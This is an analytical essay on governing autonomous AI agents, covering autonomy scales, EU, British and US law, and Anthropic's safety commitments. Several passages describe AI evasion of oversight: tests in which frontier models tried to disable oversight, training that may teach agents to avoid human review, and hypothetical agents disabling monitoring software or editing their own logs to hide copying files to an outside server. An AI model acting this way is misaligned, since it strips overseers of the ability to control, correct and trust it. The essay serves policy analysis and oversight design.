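The levels describe the user's involvement, not what the agent has permission to do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent may take, including which systems it can reach and whether it can only read data or also change it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides when and how to act. An observer-level agent that can read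 a customer database but not write to it cannot delete records, though it could still leak them if it has internet access. A collaborator-level agent with permission to delete could wipe the database while its user works on her own part of the task.

The level also does not show how many agents one person supervises. If *N* agents each ask for approval *r* times an hour, and a proper review takes *s* hours, the overseer can keep up only if

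$$N\,r\,s\leq 1$$

If each agent sends three requests an hour and each review takes two minutes, ten agents take up all of one human approver's time. Fifty agents would still be level 4 agents with a human approver, but they would send 150 requests an hour, which leaves her 24 seconds for each if she does nothing else.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so that their scale can cover systems in which agents give work to other agents. A level 1 agent in such a system takes no initiative, but its operator may be another agent that no one is watching. A rule that required "level 2 or below" would therefore also need to require that the user be human.

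### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that developers should leave the top of the scale empty. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh also co-wrote the 2026 paper on how supervising agents may erode the overseer's skill. Their scale in the 2025 paper measures how much of a program the model controls:

| Type of system | What the model does | What people still control |
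|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that does not affect what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Chooses between paths that a programmer wrote | How the functions work |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and the inputs to give it | Which functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Chooses each next step and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing |

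The paper defines full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent in a secure sandbox. Read literally, the bottom row is broader and includes ordinary coding agents, since they write and run code.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each higher level transfers some control from people to the system.
2. The underlying models are unreliable. They produce falsehoods that look correct and behave inconsistently, and in a multi-step agent one error leads to others.
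3. The more control people cede, the greater the risks to them. Actions that are safe individually can combine to cause harm, and an agent that operates a computer as a person would can delete files or spend money without setting off a warning.
4. Full autonomy removes a safeguard that the lower levels retain. At those levels developers control the code available to the agent and can, for instance, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that creates its own code could cause breaches they never foresaw, or override human control altogether.
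5. Semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risk and benefit, and full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against its harms.
6. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a nuclear false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. That check required a second source of information, which an overseer who reads only the agent's own log lacks.

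The premise about rising risk is based on a review of research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, organised around 14 values such as privacy and safety, and not on measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm. According to the same review, some benefits, including efficiency and assistance, can also grow with autonomy. A gradual rise in risk does not by itself determine where to stop, so the conclusion depends mostly on premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 is persuasive when an agent's code can reach outside systems, but weaker when the limits are enforced by something the agent cannot alter, such as a network that blocks its connections whatever code it writes.

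Feng and colleagues dispute premise 5. They agree that the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they suggest that careful development may be justified in two situations. The first is a closed environment whose effects cannot reach the outside world, which Mitchell and colleagues' narrower definition already allows. The second is when human intervention makes the result worse, for example because the information is too complex for the user to understand. Experiments in which people overrode correct outputs make the second exception a real challenge, but it only justifies keeping people out of individual decisions, not removing everyone's ability to stop the agent. Feng and colleagues themselves keep an off switch at level 5.

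Other advocates of full autonomy cite larger benefits, such as compensating for human error or using artificial general intelligence to solve problems like climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over any such system. This seems right as far as it goes, since the advocates would have to show that these benefits require giving up all human control.

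*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different scale. At level 1 a system pursues objectives that someone has set, at level 2 it adapts to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives. The paper defines a fully autonomous system as one at level 3 without responsible human oversight. The migration agent would not be fully autonomous even if the administrator only observed it, because the company set its objective.

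They consider six counterarguments, including the claim that human involvement is a bottleneck to progress. They reply that removing people would leave them redundant and deprive them of autonomy and a sense of worth. This does not answer the objection in cases where delay does serious harm. Another counterargument is that full autonomy is impossible because an AI would have no reason to change its final goal. They respond by citing tests by Meinke and colleagues (2024), in which frontier models tried to disable oversight after being strongly prompted to pursue a goal. The tests are worrying evidence that models may evade control to pursue a goal, but not clear evidence that a model chose a new goal of its own.

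The critics also disagree about whether their objection to full autonomy is temporary. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argue only that full autonomy is premature, because agents make things up, misread ambiguous instructions and leave it unclear who is accountable when they cause harm. They recommend teams of people and agents instead. Adewumi and colleagues explicitly reject a time limit on the objection. Better agents would weaken the first two complaints, and agents have improved a great deal since 2025. But greater reliability does not settle who is accountable, or whether people should keep the power to stop a system that usually works.

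### Graduated autonomy

In May 2026, an international scientific exchange on AI safety in Singapore led to ten principles for managing agents, with input from frontier developers, government institutes and academics. The principle on human oversight accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, so it recommends human decisions at fixed points, chosen based on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Under graduated autonomy, approval requirements start tighter and loosen step by step as an agent shows that it is reliable.

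Under the principle, the agent's developer builds a way for it to pause and ask for a decision, and uses data on its performance to decide when approvals can be relaxed. The deployer chooses the kinds of oversight for its own setting. If the agent passes work to other agents, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the supervision coherent.

IMDA addresses its framework to the organisation that deploys the agent. In its example of how to divide responsibilities, senior leaders define the permitted uses and product teams manage the phased rollout. Users can add their own approval requirements, such as for purchases above a certain amount. IMDA reduces Feng and colleagues' five levels to four and ties them to concrete actions. When "agent and human collaborate", for instance, the agent needs approval before it writes to a database. When "agent operates, human approves",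 it needs approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database. IMDA also suggests checkpoints for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

IMDA recommends giving a new agent first to trained users, with vetted tools and lower-risk internal systems, to limit the damage from early mistakes. IMDA's framework is voluntary, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks*. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026 with further practices and case studies, including some on automation bias.

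Neither the principle nor IMDA's original framework specifies how good a record has to be. Statistics gives a rough minimum. If an agent completes *n* similar, independent tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below *p* once

$$(1-p)^n\leq 0.05,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad n\geq\frac{3}{p}$$

It takes about 300 runs without a failure to establish a failure rate below one in 100, and about 3,000 for a rate below one in 1,000. A company might migrate its customer database only once in ten years, so it would have to rely on records from smaller or different jobs. Approval records alone also don't prove that those runs were free of failures.

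Feng and colleagues propose a test that could supply some of the evidence. An evaluator first has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then adds a little more human help each round until the agent's success rate passes a threshold. The agent's level corresponds to the least help it needed. The test measures how often the agent needs a person, but not how bad its failures are. With a 95% threshold, an agent could qualify for level 5 even if it destroyed a database in a task it failed.

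Supervision should also tighten when something goes wrong or conditions change. IMDA recommends automatic alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls. A serious alert might halt the agent until a person reviews the alert, while a minor one can wait for a scheduled check. The principles from the Singapore exchange similarly favour graded responses, from slowing the agent to isolating it and finally shutting it off.

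Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and environment. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate, in which case the developer has to renew it. If the migration agent received a new model or permission to delete records, for example, it would lose its certified level until the outside body reassessed it.

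A halt after an alert is only temporary. If the administrator investigates, finds a fault and clicks "resume", the agent continues with the same freedom as before. For autonomy to fall as well as rise in steps, a serious failure would have to cancel part of the agent's track record. The agent would then need approval again for that kind of action until it had rebuilt that record.

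## Duties in European and British law

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, can apply to an agent in two ways. If the agent's intended use falls in a category that the Act lists as high-risk, people must be able to oversee the agent. If the agent's underlying model is among the most capable, the model's developer must assess and limit large-scale risks, including loss of control. Only the rules for high-risk systems require a human overseer, and they do not apply until December 2027. British regulators apply existing law to agents.

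Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. In the earlier example of a bank's coding agent, the frontier developer is the provider of the model and the start-up is the provider of the agent. The law attaches separate duties to the model and the agent, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

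### Article 14 and the overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, will cover an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails, because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

The article first requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as discrimination by a recruitment agent. This covers risks from both the intended use and any misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

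Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might program the agent to hold each rejection email until a recruiter releases it, and instruct employers to reread a sample of rejected CVs every week. Either way, the provider must identify the measures before the system goes on the market, so it cannot leave the employer to work out what oversight the agent needs.

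The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
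- (e) intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Points (d) and (e) are harder to satisfy for an agent than for a program that only gives advice. A recruiter can reverse a ranking but not a rejection email that the candidate has already read, so she can reverse the rejection only if there is a delay before the email goes out. A stop button that stops the agent halfway through rescheduling might leave two candidates with the same interview slot. To halt in a safe state, the agent would have to finish or undo the step it was on.

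Point (b) requires the provider only to help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, not to show that she resists it. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough, but such a warning may do little for a recruiter who has to review 300 CVs in one morning.

These paragraphs do not require a person to approve each action, so an overseer who is only on the loop could satisfy all five points. Article 14 requires prior human confirmation in one case, the remote biometric identification of people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The legislators evidently chose not to require such confirmation for most high-risk systems.

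### Article 26 and the deployer's staff

Article 14 mostly covers what the provider builds. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An employer would breach this duty if it assigned oversight to a recruiter who needed a director's permission to overrule the agent.

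The staffing duty covers most of the conditions for meaningful oversight, but it does not mention time. "Support" could be read generously to include enough hours and colleagues to do the job properly. But Article 26 sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee, and it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. An employer could put one well-trained recruiter in charge of fifty agents and argue that it had complied. The article also does not require the employer to test whether the recruiter catches the agents' mistakes.

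Other parts of Article 26 are more concrete. The deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system;
- suspend its use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines;
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
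- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace;
- tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them, if it is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Deployers' duty to keep logs covers only the logs they control. If a start-up hosts an agent on its own servers, an employer that deploys it may have few of the logs an overseer would need to reconstruct a long run.

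Article 26 leaves the choice of overseer to the deployer, which knows its own staff, and names the qualities the person must have. McClune (2026) is therefore partly unfair to complain, in *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says how to meet or enforce the oversight requirement, or who the overseer is. The complaint about "how" is a good one, because neither article specifies how much competence or support is enough. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in some of this. One of their draft standards covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and they were aiming to finish by the end of 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues.

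### The dates

Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act, postponed them by 16 months. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, part of a non-profit's online edition of the Act, gives the new dates:

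| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, and their safety components | An AI safety component in a regulated machine | 2 August 2028 |

An employer that deploys a recruitment agent today has no duty under the AI Act to appoint an overseer, but other laws apply in the meantime. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, on automated decision-making, among the rules that apply to such an agent.

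### Whether coding and research agents need an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight only for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, not its autonomy, so a powerful agent may fall outside the article. In Nannini and colleagues' table of common agents, the recruitment agent is high-risk, but the coding agent and the research agent are not. The AI Act duties they list for those two come from Article 50, on transparency, which requires, for instance, that people know when they are dealing with an AI. A coding agent may also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, if its code goes into products with digital elements. The AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply to every agent, as the European Commission notes, but neither these bans nor the transparency and cybersecurity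 rules require anyone to supervise an agent's work.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under draft guidelines the Commission issued in 2026, a system cannot count as high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act if its intended purpose matches none of the uses listed there. The provider must assess the intended purpose before putting the system on the market or into service, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

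The draft also closes two possible loopholes. A provider cannot avoid high-risk status by adding a human approver, since the system's purpose stays the same. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so having it cannot exempt them. A provider also cannot split a high-risk task between several systems and have each one assessed alone. If one agent extracts facts from CVs, a second scores them and a third writes to the candidates, the draft treats the combination as a single system. Arthur Cox says that this also applies to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions, provided the actions serve a high-risk purpose. Agents that together maintain a company's website would still be outside the high-risk rules, even if there were a hundred of them.

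Article 14's coverage is odd if its purpose is to control autonomous systems. A simple program that ranks CVs will need an overseer, while an agent that rewrites a retailer's stock system over two unsupervised days probably will not. The coverage makes more sense as protection for people in areas such as employment and policing, where a bad decision can seriously harm them. Some agents that run code or respond to emergencies will be high-risk, because the Act's list includes certain uses in critical infrastructure and emergency calls. A general coding or research agent is not on the list, so using one to help build its next model does not place a frontier developer under an Article 14 duty.

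### Agents that may be unable to comply

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Drift means that an agent's behaviour changes while it is in service, for example because it accumulates memories or adjusts to feedback.

The argument relies on the Act's distinction between adaptation that the provider anticipated and a "substantial modification" of the system. If the provider cannot trace how the agent's behaviour has changed, it cannot show which kind of change has occurred, and therefore cannot show that the agent in use is still the one it assessed. Article 14 creates a related difficulty, since a recruiter can hardly detect "unexpected performance" if what she should expect keeps changing.

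Nannini and colleagues also point to a risk from reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. If pausing for human review tends to lower an agent's reward, training may teach the agent to avoid review. A stop button would then be a weaker safeguard than it was when the provider designed it.

The conclusion applies only to agents that are both high-risk and untraceable, so a provider might avoid the problem by fixing the model version, recording every change to the agent's memory and resetting the agent when its behaviour strays. Providers also have until at least the end of 2027 to comply. But the finding does give them a reason to restrict how agents learn during use. Nannini and colleagues recommend that every provider start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, and they doubt that providers should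 start by classifying its architecture. This seems sensible, because an overseer needs much of the same information.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act separately regulates general-purpose models, whatever they are later used for. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for such models. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

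Training compute is a weak indicator of what a model can do as an agent. The European Commission can therefore also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, and it says that the model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A smaller model that was unusually good at working alone could qualify this way. Designation would give its provider duties to manage risk, but would not make each agent built on the model a high-risk system.

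Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary. A provider may comply with the Act by other means, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission's page on agents cites these parts of it:

| Part of the Code | Subject | What a signatory does |
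|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, points 5 and 7 | Ability to operate autonomously and to plan over long periods | Considers these abilities as possible sources of systemic risk |
| Appendix 1.3.3, points 1, 4 and 12 | Access to tools, level of human oversight, interaction with other AI systems | Considers the conditions in which the model will run |
| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Realistic testing | Tests the model with scaffolding and tools that match its expected use, and tries at least as hard as a relevant attacker to bring out its abilities |
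| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Safe "ecosystems" of agents | May use techniques such as identifying models, special communication protocols and incident monitoring |

The same list of capabilities includes evading human oversight and automating AI research and development, both of which matter for agents that a frontier developer uses internally.

Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code defines it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Suppose a developer plans to release a model that will mostly power coding agents. It would proceed roughly as follows:

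1. It writes scenarios in which people could lose control, such as an agent disabling the monitoring software on the server where it works.
2. It tests the model with realistic tools, and takes steps to keep the model from hiding its abilities during the tests.
3. It compares the results with measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached, and leaves a margin for error.
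4. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model as necessary, and repeats the assessment.
5. Before release, it sends the AI Office, the Commission's body for these rules, a report that justifies its decision and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test.

This process is serious, but it does not impose a duty of human oversight. In the Code, the level of oversight is one of many possible sources of risk, so a developer could respond to dangerous autonomy by filtering outputs or restricting access, without changing supervision. None of the Code's eight examples of safety measures specifically mentions a human overseer, though the list is open-ended and a signatory could add one. Signatories also set their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must justify both choices to the AI Office.

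The Code goes further than Article 14 on internal use. Signatories commit to proceed with the development or use of a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable, and the Code's definition of "use" includes the developer's own. They also commit to lighter tests at suitable points throughout the model's life. But the deadlines for the full assessment and the report to the AI Office depend on when the model goes on the market, so a developer could run a powerful model internally for months before a report was due. The report must describe how the developer has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This information is valuable, but it may come too late to help supervise the agents concerned.

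### What the EU can enforce now

The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with powers that include demanding information, obtaining access to models and recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes loss of control as one of the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Enforcement of the transparency rules and of the bans on certain practices also began on 2 August 2026.

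The AI Office enforces the rules for an agent when the same company provides both the agent and its model, as OpenAI does with Codex. If a start-up builds its agent on another company's model, a national authority usually enforces the rules for the agent, while the AI Office oversees the model's provider. Someone investigating a failure may therefore need evidence from both regulators. The Commission concedes that enforcement will depend on whether member states give their authorities enough resources. Employees of model providers can report possible violations through a confidential channel, which could matter when providers use agents internally.

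The European Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary". It has invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security, and may develop further strategies if it sees a need.

### The British approach

British regulators start from the organisation's responsibility, whatever the category of agent. On 30 October 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the data-protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom) issued a joint statement on personal AI agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The statement explains how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to these agents, according to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). In a November letter to ministers, published by the DRCF (2026), the regulators set out their expectations of firms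 that bring such products to market.

The principle behind this approach is that an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law stays the same however autonomous its agent is. An earlier DRCF paper set this out, according to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*. If a retailer's shopping assistant misleads customers, the retailer can't defend itself by saying that no employee wrote the message. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes that one such assistant could raise concerns for all four regulators at once.

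This principle covers more agents than Article 14 does, because it does not depend on a list of high-risk uses. A British company is responsible for a data breach whether a recruitment agent or a coding agent caused it. But the principle makes the company responsible for the outcome without requiring it to supervise the agent. A company may appoint an overseer because it fears liability, or it may decide that occasional penalties cost less than an overseer's salary. EU law will at least require certain deployers to appoint an overseer before any harm occurs.

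Existing law also works best when it is clear whose failure caused the harm. The law firm Ashurst highlights the DRCF paper's "many hands" problem, in which accountability becomes fragmented between the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer as errors pass from one agent to another. Telling the deployer that it remains responsible shows the victim whom to pursue first, but the cause may be a weakness in the model that only the frontier developer could have found. The October statement is about personal agents, so it offers little guidance on the coding and research agents that frontier developers use internally.

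## Duties in American law and developers' own frameworks

American states regulate frontier developers directly, regardless of how customers use their models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The plan must cover models that the company uses only internally. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. None of the three laws requires anyone to supervise an agent, so how closely a person watches one depends mostly on what its developer has promised.

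### Who SB 53 covers

AGORA's archived copy of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The count includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, when models often learn to work as agents.

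Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model when they release it, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large ones must have a framework, and only they face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's Attorney General must seek in court. The start-up and the bank in the earlier example have no duties under SB 53, since neither trained the model.

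### From internal use to release

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January, uses it for research agents inside the company, and releases it in June. By January the developer must have published a frontier AI framework, and it must comply with that framework. The framework describes how the developer approaches ten subjects, from cybersecurity to the use of outside assessors. Two of them concern internal use: how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms.

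Between January and June, the public would learn little about this model. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party, so internal use does not count. The developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

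In June the developer publishes its transparency report, which summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If it postpones the release, it can postpone this report too. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause may well be sensible, but SB 53 does not require the company to tell the public how it supervises agents running on a model it is holding back.

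A developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their theft or alteration, if death or injury results;
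- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception of the developer is reportable even if nobody is hurt, which makes that category the most useful one for oversight. For example, an internal research agent might edit its own action log to hide that it copied files to an outside server. The developer would have to report this if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge. If the agent worked at a bank and misled only the bank's team leader, the category would not apply because the agent would not have deceived its developer. An agent's accidental deletion of a customer's database would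 normally fall outside all four categories, even if the customer went bankrupt.

### Where human oversight appears in SB 53

SB 53 uses the words "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to help define catastrophic risk. Such a risk must be foreseeable and material. It must also involve a single incident in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Finally, the model must do one of three things:

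- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

In logical form, the definition is

$$\text{catastrophic risk}=H\wedge\big(W\vee(X\wedge\neg O)\vee E\big)$$

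where *H* is a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale, *W* is help with a weapon, *X* is a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, *O* is meaningful human oversight and *E* is evasion of control. Oversight appears only as something whose absence helps to put a risk in the catastrophic category. A developer that leaves a thousand agents running unwatched has not broken SB 53 by doing so, unless its own framework promised otherwise.

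Suppose a developer has an agent test the security of the company's network, and a supervisor must approve each command. She approves all 600 in one shift, spending a few seconds on each. With some of these commands, the agent enters an outside payment network and shuts it down, causing $2 billion in damage. No weapon was involved, and the agent arguably did not evade anyone's control, since it ran only commands she had approved. Whether this was a catastrophic risk therefore depends on whether her approvals were "meaningful" oversight.

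The company could argue that they were, because a person authorised every command. SB 53 does not define "meaningful", but the word has to exclude something, most obviously approval by someone who does not know what she is approving. On this reading, the attack fits the definition and the developer must report it.

The company would have a better argument if the supervisor had understood and blocked one dangerous command out of the 600. SB 53 refers to oversight, intervention *or* supervision, so all three must be missing, and the company could claim that blocking the command was meaningful intervention. The law does not specify how much intervention is enough.

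The definition also concerns foreseeable risk, so a developer has to judge in advance whether supervision will be meaningful. A developer that assumes its supervisors will pay attention can leave this attack out of its risk assessment. An ineffective approval step could therefore reduce the number of risks that a company has to manage.

Even on the strict reading, SB 53 does not penalise the poor supervision itself. The developer can be liable for failing to report the attack, for misleading the public about its risks, or for breaking its own framework. If the developer promised in its framework only that a person would approve each command, it did not break the framework.

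### What New York and Illinois change

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shares California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the phrase about oversight, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical frameworks. New York's wording is slightly stricter, however. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York could use this stricter wording against a developer whose framework says almost nothing. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will also have the power to make rules, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

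Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 and made the state the first to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among the requirements of New York's original act, but the amended version does not require one.

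| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours from reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Time to report imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
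| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an auditor each year with experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and without taking notes.

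The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency, which include following its own framework. The report must explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

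Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. An audit of human oversight can verify only as much as the developer promised. If a developer's framework commits it to having a trained engineer review every serious alert about an internal agent within four hours, an auditor can compare the time of each alert with the time of its review. If the developer commits only to monitoring "in proportion to risk", the auditor has very little to check. Even in the first case, the auditor might confirm that the engineer opened each alert on time without finding out whether she understood it. Illinois does not require auditors to plant errors or otherwise test her attention.

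The audits could still influence practice well beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers will deploy and operate their models nationwide.

### What Anthropic promises about its own agents

State law may bind a company to a different safety document from its best-known one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and separate compliance documents address statutory requirements. For SB 53, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which it says covers sabotage by AI and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The penalty for breaking one's own framework presumably applies to that document. A false promise in the voluntary policy could still be unlawful if it misled people about how the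 company manages catastrophic risk.

The voluntary policy explains more fully how Anthropic makes decisions about internal use. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest that Anthropic listed on 2 December. Its main commitment is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models, including any that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days after determining that it qualifies to publish an analysis of it.

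Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes two kinds of safeguard for internal use of its models. Asynchronous monitoring examines models' actions afterwards, partly with automated tools. Blocking measures, which include sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes, can prevent an action. An agent under asynchronous monitoring alone can act without prior human approval.

In the report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from internal use "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment behind it is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but a review by Anthropic's own model is no substitute for one by someone outside the company.

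Stricter measures depend on a threshold for automated AI research. It has two alternative conditions. Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe *or expect* progress at double the normal rate. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, a ninefold gain overall. Double that rate means two normal years of progress in one:

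$$(3\times 3)^2=81$$

Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed.

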